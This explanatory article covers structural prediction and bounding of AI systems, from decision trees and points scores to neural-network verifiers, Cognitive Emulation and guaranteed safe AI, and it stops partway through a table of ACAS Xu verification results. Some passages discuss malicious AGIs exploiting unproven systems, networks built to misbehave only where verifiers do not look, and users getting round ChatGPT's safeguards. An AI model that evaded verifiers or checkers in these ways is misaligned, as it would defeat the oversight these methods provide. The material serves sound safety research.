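# Predicting and bounding the behaviour of structurally simple AI systems

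## What it means to predict or bound an AI system from its structure

The structure of an AI system is the arrangement of parts that turns its inputs into outputs, such as the tests in a decision tree, the rules in an expert system, or the weights in a neural network. One way to learn how a system behaves is to run it and watch. Another is structural analysis, which tries to work out from the parts what the system will do and what it can never do, without relying on a sample of past runs.

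Predicting behaviour from structure looks easy for some systems. PREDICT, a formula used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, computes a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from twelve predictors and three interaction terms. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) explains the whole formula, part by part. Nobody has done anything similar for a large language model with billions of weights. Many systems lie between these two, and their size is a poor guide to whether a person can understand them.

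### Knowing the rules and knowing what follows from them

The question is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People usually repeat this as the claim that a machine does only what we order it to do, which seems to imply that if we wrote the orders, we know what will happen.

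In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that machines surprised him all the time. He traced the view that they cannot to an assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to make, that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. The assumption is often useful but false. Working out consequences takes effort, and Turing admitted that he tended to skip or rush it. He also described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to study the replies and then predict the reply to a number they had not tried.

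Turing's example covers only a challenger who sees the program's replies but not the program itself. Someone who had the program could follow it step by step and, with enough patience, predict every reply correctly. The argument about consequences matters more for structural analysis because it applies even to someone who has the program.

Turing noted in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* criticises his reply because Lovelace wrote about originating, while Turing answered about surprise. That seems fair as a reading of Lovelace, but surprise is what matters for prediction, since a machine may originate nothing and still do things its makers did not foresee. Lovelace came close to this point herself when she observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long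 as someone knew the series of operations.

### Three kinds of simplicity

"Simple" can mean that a system has few parts, that a person can read each part, or that people know every step of its mechanism from input to output. A system can be simple in one of these senses but not the others.

XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the manufacturer DEC, consisted of if-then rules. A person can read one such rule, but the whole system was large. It grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and about half of them changed every year.

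Now take a network with four inputs, two layers of sixteen units and one output. It has 37 nodes and 336 connections, and the arithmetic is schoolwork. Yet every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so, as Merry and colleagues point out, nothing marks where one function ends and another begins. It has few parts and a known mechanism, and its parts mean nothing to a reader. (ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes one with 432 parameters that its researchers tried and failed to understand fully.)

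A system with a known mechanism can also have a vast number of parts. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the stored case most similar to the new one and copies its class. If the classifier stores a million photographs, its mechanism can still be described in one sentence, but the system is enormous and no single stored pixel means much.

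Readable parts do not guarantee a known mechanism. Suppose a reader knows that one part of a model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. If the parts yield 2 and 3, the answer could be 5 or 6, depending on whether the model adds or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues conclude that the way parts combine needs its own explanation. Turing's small program has few parts, but for someone who sees only its replies, it has neither readable parts nor a known mechanism.

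### One tree, three questions

Suppose a hospital uses this decision tree to guess how many days a new patient will stay:

- Age 65 or under: 1 day.
- Age over 65, systolic blood pressure 100 or above: 3 days.
- Age over 65, systolic blood pressure below 100: 5 days.

A **prediction** identifies the system's output for one input. For a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, two comparisons show that the output is 3 days.

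The model can never output more than 5 days, because every input follows exactly one path and the paths end in 1, 3 and 5. This is a **bound**, a statement about every input in some set. It covers patients the hospital has never met and mistyped inputs, such as an age of 700. A narrower bound is that nobody aged 65 or under gets more than 1 day. We can derive both bounds without any patient data.

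How often the tree outputs 5 depends on the patients as well as its structure. With complete records, the hospital could run the tree on every patient and count. Suppose it knows only that 40% of its patients are over 65 and that 10% have blood pressure below 100. If age and low blood pressure are independent, the hospital can **estimate** that the tree outputs 5 for 4% of patients. Without that assumption, it can prove only that the share is between 0 and 10%, because anywhere from none to all of the patients with low blood pressure could be over 65.

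The 4% estimate is more informative than the range but less safe. If a doctor then reports that low blood pressure is more common among the old, the estimate has to change, while the range stays true. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the same trade-off for neural networks. A proof has to allow for the worst way the parts might interact, while an estimate assumes no interaction until someone points one out, so it remains open to revision.

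All three answers are about the tree, not hospital stays, so they can be correct even if the tree forecasts those stays badly. Merry and colleagues make the same point about explanations, which can be complete and accurate even when the model they explain is wrong about the world.

The questions also differ in difficulty, sometimes in unexpected ways. Nobody could compute a weighted sum of 10,000 features by hand in a reasonable time. But if each feature lies between 0 and 1, a computer can immediately find the largest possible output by adding all the positive weights to the constant term. Some very short rules, applied repeatedly to their own output, stay within known limits, but long-range forecasts of their output still fail.

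### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Researchers often call a model "transparent" or "interpretable" without saying which of these properties they mean. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished three senses of transparency, and its labels are still in use.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large decision tree can take few steps to use. A balanced tree with about a thousand leaves needs only ten comparisons per prediction, so a person can predict single outputs of a tree too large to understand as a whole. Lipton argued that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree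 may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered features does not qualify. Lipton warned against taking readable weights at face value, since the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Merry and colleagues add that a person can read any weight in a regression with 10,000 features, but the summary "they all add up" is true and explains almost nothing.

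Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* to describe the learning algorithm, not the finished model. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning has no such guarantee on a new problem. Later work uses the term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to the procedure that generates an output, and so includes nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined. This looser definition would seem to include any network with published weights, even the deep networks that Lipton excluded.

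Roughly, then, simulatability goes with few parts, decomposability with readable parts, and the newer sense of algorithmic transparency with a known mechanism.

### Three types of network

In a **ReLU network**, each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and replaces any negative result with zero. This last operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Once we know which units are active and which output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, so the input space divides into regions with one linear formula on each. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of regions may grow exponentially with the network's depth.

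A **recurrent network** processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step. In the AlgZoo networks, for instance, the new state is ReLU(W × old state + w × current item), where W and w are fixed weights. The same few weights apply at every step, so a short description can specify a long computation.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the **transformer**, which drops this chain of states. Most language models now use this design. For each position in the sequence, an attention step computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) describes the version that generates text, in which a mask keeps each position from using information from later ones.

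### Specifications and verifiers

A bound must be stated exactly before it can be proved. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) give the usual form in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*: if the input belongs to a set X, then the output belongs to a set Y. Such a statement is called a **specification**. For the hospital's tree, X was every possible patient and Y was every number up to 5. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y might contain every output that assigns the photograph's label. A proof of that specification would not cover pictures outside X.

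A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specification. It is **sound** if it never reports a false property as proved. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as **complete** if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the verifier answer "true" whenever the property is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, as is completeness in this weaker sense, but achieving both together is hard. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and one that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete in the weaker sense.

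A toy network shows why a quick method can fail to prove a true specification. The network's output is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with x between 0 and 2, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. This is true, because the output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. A complete verifier would prove it by treating those two pieces separately. A quick method instead tracks the range of each unit. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 2. This range is an **over-approximation**, meaning that it contains every possible output and some impossible ones. The method can prove that the output never exceeds 2, but it has to return "unknown" for the actual specification because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

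Soundness in this sense applies to a network computed with exact real numbers. Computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues give an example in double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Someone has to plant this kind of misbehaviour deliberately, but almost any network that runs in floating-point arithmetic differs a little from the one in the proof.

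### Testing as the baseline

Structural methods compete with an easy alternative, which is to run the system on N randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the typical error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs where a naive calculation suggests 50%. About 10,000 samples reveal the gap, since the typical error is then 0.005, half the gap. The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the system is, which is a large part of why sampling is hard to beat.

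If a system passes all N independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. A system with failure rate p passes every test with probability (1 − p)^N, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In medicine this is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 2,995 cases without a failure, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates for software that reads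 financial documents.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. When the mix of test cases differs from the mix in operation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) re-weights the results by how often each class of situation is expected to occur. The financial-documents paper warns that 95% limits calculated separately for many kinds of error do not hold jointly with 95% confidence.

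Even under ideal conditions, the 3/N bound on the failure rate never reaches zero. A million tests without a failure still allow a rate of three per million, which could mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion requests daily. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs that someone chooses deliberately, because those aren't drawn at random. Liu and colleagues note that networks that do well on a large sample may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

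## The view that AI should be built from parts people can read

A clean test record leaves room for failures that nobody sampled, and the owner of an opaque network often has little else to go on. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stay out of this position when the stakes are high, as in criminal justice, lending and medicine. They should use a readable model, meaning one whose every step a person can follow. (Her own word is "interpretable".)

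### Why not explain an opaque model afterwards?

The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation to it. Merry and colleagues describe two common ways of doing this. LIME and similar methods fit a simple model, such as a small regression or decision tree, that approximates the opaque model around a single prediction. Attribution methods score how much each input mattered, so people can see what the model used but not how it used it.

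Rudin's 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* argues that an explanation added to an opaque model is itself a model, and can be wrong about the one it explains. If the two agreed on every possible input, the explanation could replace the opaque model. If they disagree on some inputs, some people will get a false account of how the system decided their case and will have no way of telling.

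The problem is worse for bounds than for single predictions. Suppose a hospital replaces its decision tree for predicting length of stay with an opaque network. The network outputs 1 day for recorded ages up to 65, 3 days for ages 66 to 120, and 40 days for anything higher, but nobody knows this. An analyst fits a small tree to the network's answers on 10,000 real patients. The tree has two leaves, 1 day and 3 days, and matches the network on all of them. The analyst can now prove that the tree's output never exceeds 3 days, but the proof doesn't apply to the network, which will output 40 days if someone mistypes an age as 700.

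Rudin also thinks that readable models can end up more accurate, because people can correct them. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The power company's engineers could discuss the logistic regression with her team, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data. This is her own account of one project, but the mechanism is plausible, because engineers can't object to a weight they can't see.

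### What inspection yields

The largest output a decision tree can give is its largest leaf value. A reader can also check whether raising an input can ever lower the output. In the hospital's original tree, raising the age never shortens the predicted stay, but raising blood pressure from below 100 to 100 or more can shorten it by 2 days for a patient over 65.

A **rule list** is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides. Suppose a lender uses this one:

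- If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, pass the case to a person.
- Otherwise, if income is above £40,000, approve.
- Otherwise, if debts are below £1,000, approve.
- Otherwise, refuse.

Nobody with a recent missed payment gets automatic approval, whatever their income, because the top rule applies first. The list never refuses anyone who earns more than £40,000, and a higher income can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. Because the order of the rules matters, someone who read only the line about income would wrongly think that every applicant above £40,000 gets approved. The twentieth line of a long list applies only if its own condition holds and the nineteen above it fail, so the list can be hard to follow even when every line is short.

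A **points score** gives whole numbers of points for a few items and adds them up. Here is an invented one for the risk that a patient returns to hospital within a month:

| Item | Allowed values | Points per unit | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions in the past year (a) | 0 to 3 | +2 | 0 to 6 |
| Aged over 75 (b) | 0 or 1 | +3 | 0 or 3 |
| Long-term illnesses (c) | 0 to 4 | +1 | 0 to 4 |
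| Carer at home (d) | 0 or 1 | −2 | −2 or 0 |

The score is 2a + 3b + c − 2d. Its maximum is 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 13 and its minimum is −2. Past admissions can move the score by 6 points, more than any other item. Age has the largest weight but can move the score by only 3 points, because its value ranges from 0 to 1. Having a carer at home is the only item with a negative weight, so it is the only one that lowers the score when its value rises.

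More specific bounds are just as quick to work out. If the hospital flags patients who score 10 or more, it will never flag anyone without an admission in the past year, because the other items add up to 7 at most. An error in one item changes the score by no more than 6 points. The score has only 80 possible combinations of inputs, so someone could check them all, but the weights are enough to establish these bounds. With thirty yes-or-no items there would be more than a billion combinations, but a reader would still need only the thirty weights.

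In general, a score w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, in which each item xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, reaches its maximum when every item with a positive weight equals uᵢ and every item with a negative weight equals lᵢ. Item i can change the score by at most |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ). These limits depend on the ranges, whereas the limits on the hospital's tree did not. If the software lets a clerk enter 30 admissions instead of 3, the readmission score can reach 67.

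Many scores convert the total into a probability. Suppose the hospital uses 1/(1 + e^(10 − s)), where s is the score. The probability always rises with s, so its maximum is about 95%, at 13 points. But the effect of an item depends on the patient's starting score. The 3 points for age raise the probability from about 5% to 50% for a patient who starts at 7, but leave it below 0.02% for one who starts at −2. So a reader who wants the largest effect of an item has to decide whether to measure it in points or in probability.

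A **generalised additive model** replaces each weight with a curve, so the score becomes f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Rudin gives the example of age. A linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk that someone commits another crime should fall with age and then level off. A curve can follow that pattern, and a person can still read it on a graph. The highest possible score is the sum of the highest points on the curves, and the most an item can change the score is the difference between the highest and lowest points of its curve.

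Raising an item can now lower the score, depending on the shape of the item's curve. Merry and colleagues give the example f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀, with β₁ positive. Its slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is negative below 50 and positive above it, so the risk falls until age 50 and then rises. If β₁ is 0.01, going from 20 to 50 lowers the score by 9 points, and going from 50 to 80 raises it by 9.

Interactions between items make a score harder to read. Suppose the readmission score gave 4 extra points to patients over 75 who have a carer at home. Having a carer would then lower the score by 2 for younger patients and raise it by 2 for older ones, so no single number would describe its effect. Items that exclude each other cause a milder problem. If a score had one item for "under 40" and another for "over 75", nobody could collect points for both, so adding up the item maxima would give an upper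 bound that is correct but looser than necessary.

All of this concerns what a careful reader could work out. Whether real readers do so is a question for experiments.

### The Rashomon argument

Readable models are of little use if they predict badly, and in a 2001 paper the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that he thought they usually did. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He also noted that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Together, these models make up the dataset's **Rashomon set**.

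Rudin argues that Breiman missed the connection between his two ideas. Where the Rashomon effect is large, the Occam dilemma should generally disappear. Her argument draws on a 2022 paper that she wrote with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, *On the existence of simpler machine learning models*, and on their later work about noise:

1. Outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so no model can predict every case.
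2. Noise increases the variance of the loss, the penalty that a model pays for its errors. Models then generalise less well, and their users see worse results on test data.
3. Users respond by moving to a less complex class of models. This gives simpler models directly, and a larger share of the models in the class now perform about equally well.
4. A large Rashomon set probably contains at least one whole "ball" of models, meaning a model together with everything sufficiently close to it.
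5. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A big enough ball around a complicated model therefore contains a simpler one.
6. That simpler model belongs to the Rashomon set, so it is about as accurate as the complicated one.

The typical error of a measured failure rate depends on how often the model fails. With 1,000 test cases and a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the measured rate is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points. If the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the typical error is about 0.1 points. A one-point difference between two models could easily be chance on the first task but would be obvious on the second.

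A simpler model can be almost as accurate as a more complicated one. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, the curve x + 0.1x² and the straight line 1.1x differ by 0.1x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.025. If noise gives the curve an average error of 0.30, the line's average error is at most 0.325. The two models are therefore equally good by any standard that ignores differences in average error of up to 0.03.

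Rudin assumes that there is enough noise to produce a large Rashomon set and that functions from the simpler class can approximate those from the more complex class well enough. Even under these assumptions, Rudin concludes only that a good simple model probably exists.

Someone still has to find an accurate simple model, and Rudin thinks Breiman was wrong to give trees a B because he was really grading CART, the tree-building algorithm that he and three colleagues published in 1984. CART chooses splits and prunes branches by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, which was probably the most that computers of the time could do. Newer programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, and for some datasets they can list every good one.

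Breiman had also heard a counterexample from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley commented on the 2001 paper that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. Some researchers who want readable models disagree with her. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, write that people today often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes. Measuring how much capability readable models lose would settle more of this dispute than the general argument can.

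A model can also be simpler in the argument's sense without being readable in practice. A quadratic polynomial is simpler than a polynomial of degree five, but a quadratic in 100 variables can have 5,151 coefficients. Rudin means a much smaller model, one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The argument applies to such models only if one that small can approximate the complicated model, and this has to be checked for each task.

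The Rashomon effect means that people who care about bounds can choose among equally accurate models. Two equally accurate readmission scores might treat long-term illnesses differently, so that only one of them can give a sicker patient a lower score. The hospital can choose the other with little or no loss of accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues recommend comparing equally accurate models to find ones that are also fair, private and consistent with known causes. Because such models can differ, nobody should read a model's weights as a description of the world. Breiman gave the example of two statisticians whose models both fit the data but give different pictures of nature's mechanism.

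### Tasks with little noise

Many tasks seem to fall outside the argument. A photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, for example, so the label isn't random once the image is given. Rudin accepts this, writing that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent for such problems, and that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

She answers that these are a different class of problem. Breiman's examples, such as predicting ozone levels, were noisy, and so are the prediction tasks in medicine and criminal justice that she cares about. On many noisy problems, she says, complex networks have made no progress "because they can't". Most noisy problems with tabular data need a model only slightly more complex than a linear one.

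This answer defends the argument by narrowing it. The narrower argument works well for parole decisions and credit scores, but high-stakes problems aren't always noisy. Whether an X-ray shows a broken bone is a high-stakes question with a fairly definite answer, and the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect that a model that fits on an index card could answer it.

Language also doesn't fit neatly into Rudin's division. She counts it among the tasks with little noise, but a language model learns by predicting the next word, and many different words can follow the same text. That makes the training task noisy in her sense, yet large networks do it far better than any small readable model. Presumably the assumption about approximation fails here, since no small model comes close to computing what the large network does. So noise alone isn't enough to ensure that a small readable model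 can match a large one, and the argument gives the least reason to expect a match for the systems whose behaviour people most want to bound.

### Cognitive Emulation

A readable system that can do general intellectual work therefore requires a different approach. Conjecture, a London AI safety company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, tried to develop one. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building "predictably boundable systems" instead of a general AI that shares human values, which Conjecture considered a much harder problem.

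The systems would copy the steps of human reasoning without simulating the brain, so a chess program, for example, would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are. Conjecture wanted each step to do what its description said and nothing else, whether it ran on a neural network or on ordinary code.

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. It expected to need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and track every place it occurred. It modelled this approach on the programming language Rust, which protects against unsafe memory access by default. Programmers must use the keyword "unsafe" to mark any section of Rust code that gives up this protection.

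Tracking what an opaque part can affect can produce a bound. In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to read complaint letters. The model has to return "refund", "refuse" or "pass to a person", and ordinary code rejects any other answer and pays at most £50 per letter. Nobody knows how the model chooses, but the shop knows that one letter can't cost it more than £50 in refunds. This bound comes entirely from the readable code around the model. It doesn't restrict which letters get refunds, so a fraudster who learns what to write could still collect £50,000 with a thousand letters. If the model could also write commands for another program to run, the shop would have no bound without a further limit on that program.

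Conjecture ended its proposal with five requirements for the finished system:

1. It consists of building blocks, from machine learning or ordinary computing, that people can understand, discover and implement.
2. It contains little enough Magic that people can still put bounds on its capabilities and on the consequences of using it.
3. People understand and bound it well enough to ensure that its behaviour and capabilities do not suddenly change.
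4. Its capabilities stay roughly within the human range, and when in doubt it fails in the ways that humans fail.
5. People can direct it at many useful problems without it drifting into dangerous behaviour, as long as the user is careful.

The human range mattered because laws and institutions already assume it. As a test, Conjecture proposed that these systems should be able to replace the people in any scheme that relies on people without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. But the safety of the human range comes from long experience with humans. Conjecture wrote that human thinking is not unusually robust in extreme conditions and that its advantage is familiarity. So even a perfect copy of human reasoning would have only the human track record as evidence of its safety, which is weaker than a bound derived from structure.

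The proposal left out most of what an engineer would need. Conjecture said it was withholding technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. The proposal gave no way to measure Magic and didn't say how much would be too much. It also didn't explain how understanding the parts would let someone bound the behaviour of the whole system. This step is easy for a points score, because the parts are just added together. Human reasoning has no equally simple rule for combining its parts, so people may not understand the whole system even if they can read every part.

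Conjecture also expected that making systems readable would slow progress. It compared the chess programs Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which is much stronger and in some sense simpler. The comparison is rather awkward for the proposal because the stronger program relies more on Magic.

### What became of it

A year later, Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that the company was "all in" on Cognitive Emulation and had begun work with its first business customers. Its researchers were breaking tasks into basic steps and building hybrids of language models and ordinary software to carry out those steps. Leahy claimed that the hybrids could perform the steps with perfect accuracy, and that a system that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times without error.

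Leahy gave no data for this, and the claim depends heavily on the word "perfect". If each step works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 99% of the time, but a chain of a thousand succeeds only about 37% of the time. Testing can't show that a step is perfect, since by the rule of three even a long run of successes leaves room for some failures. A claim of perfection would have to be justified by the structure of the step, and Leahy didn't say how to do that for a step that runs on a language model.

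By December 2024, Cognitive Emulation had become a more distant goal. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) made it the last of five phases, though they said some work on it was already done. The earlier phases were a software platform called Tactics, a programming language called CTAC, methods for combining many simple programs, and methods for teaching a model new things while tracking what it learns. For the teaching phase, they wanted an "empty" language model, trained on patterns but not facts, so that people could add facts one at a time and watch how the model generalised from them. They couldn't afford to build one, and they called the research "highly speculative".

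The roadmap's most useful example is Voyager, a system built by other researchers in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing small programs. Voyager stores what it learns as code, so a person can review a new skill before it runs, pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards. Leahy and Alfour saw this as a way to extend a system's abilities without making its network more opaque. They also noticed the code getting messier. Alongside sensible skills such as "craftChest", Voyager had saved "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". The collection was becoming harder to manage, although every file was still readable.

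Conjecture did not reach the last phase. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his interviews and writings, the company changed its product strategy in 2025 under pressure from limited funding and commercial competition. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. A company with a good design can still run out of money, so the closure is weak evidence against building AI from readable parts. A more serious problem is that the approach lacks a step from understanding the parts to bounding the behaviour of the whole system. Leahy wanted safety claims to follow from explicit assumptions and specifications, but said that they would not necessarily be formal proofs.

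## The view that only a machine-checked proof bounds behaviour

Unlike Leahy, some researchers insist on formal proofs, because people who read a system can overlook cases. Suppose hospital software has one rule to sound an alarm if a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees and another to stay silent if it is below 38 degrees. Both rules are easy to read, but a busy reader may not notice that neither covers exactly 38 degrees. Anyone who tried to prove that the software always reaches a decision would get stuck on that case, and a proof checker would reject an argument that skipped it.

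On this view, a system's structure matters because it makes proof possible, whether or not a person can read the system. A decision tree with thousands of nodes is too big for a person to work through, but a computer can check every path because each is a list of comparisons. People don't need to be able to read the proof either, but they do need to trust the program that checks it, which can be small, and to understand the statement it proves.

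### Guaranteed Safe AI

Several proposals of this kind share a design that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

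Some specifications, such as "this robot arm never receives a command to move faster than one metre per second", need no world model because they concern only the controller's output. Whether the arm ever injures anyone also depends on where people stand, what they do next and how hard a moving arm hits. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes as well as outputs, so they have to describe the world in which the outputs take effect.

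"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 has a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 uses models that someone has proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The hospital tree's limit of 5 days seems to belong at level 5, because it concerns only the tree. The paper has a similar scale for specifications, from none to one that captures everything people might want in every context.

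A "guarantee" here can be a proof that a system always meets its specification, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. The estimate is much weaker because at any given moment it could still be too low.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give this kind of assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but the engineers didn't use machine-checked proofs. They also relied on safety margins and on tests of their materials, so the history of bridges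 doesn't show that formal proof is necessary.

The AI in this design can stay opaque. Suppose an unreadable network plans routes for a delivery drone, and a checker approves a route only if it can prove that the route avoids every no-fly zone on the map. The proof depends on the structure of the route and the checker, much as the shop's £50 refund limit depended on the code around its language model.

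### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both later worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expected to surpass the best humans in areas such as coding and hacking. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are often hard to find but easy to check, so people could let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof about it. A simple checker would catch a false proof whatever the AI's motives.

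This idea extends *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware that runs code only if it comes with an acceptable proof, and wanted to apply the same principle to physical machines. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. A DNA synthesis machine would not fill the order without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly without one.

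They expected neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs. They did not expect the finished programs to be neural networks, because the insides of language models looked "far too messy" for easy verification. People would stay in charge of the specifications, and AI would help make them complete.

The "only path" claim is close to true by definition if a guarantee has to be a proof. A more substantial claim is that malicious AGIs would very probably find and exploit the weaknesses of any system that lacks a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that serious flaws keep turning up even in basic software such as the remote-login program ssh. This makes the prediction plausible for large software systems, but it is weaker evidence about a small system with few ways to fail.

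### ACAS Xu

By then researchers had been proving properties of small networks for several years. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a table of more than 2 gigabytes that linked sensor readings to advice, and worried that certified aircraft hardware wouldn't have enough memory for it. They trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement.

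Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

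Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, objected that this couldn't rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the tested points. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property, and proves the property if it can show that none exists. They tried it on ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result |
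| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3. Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. Other aircraft straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
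| 5. Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Other aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
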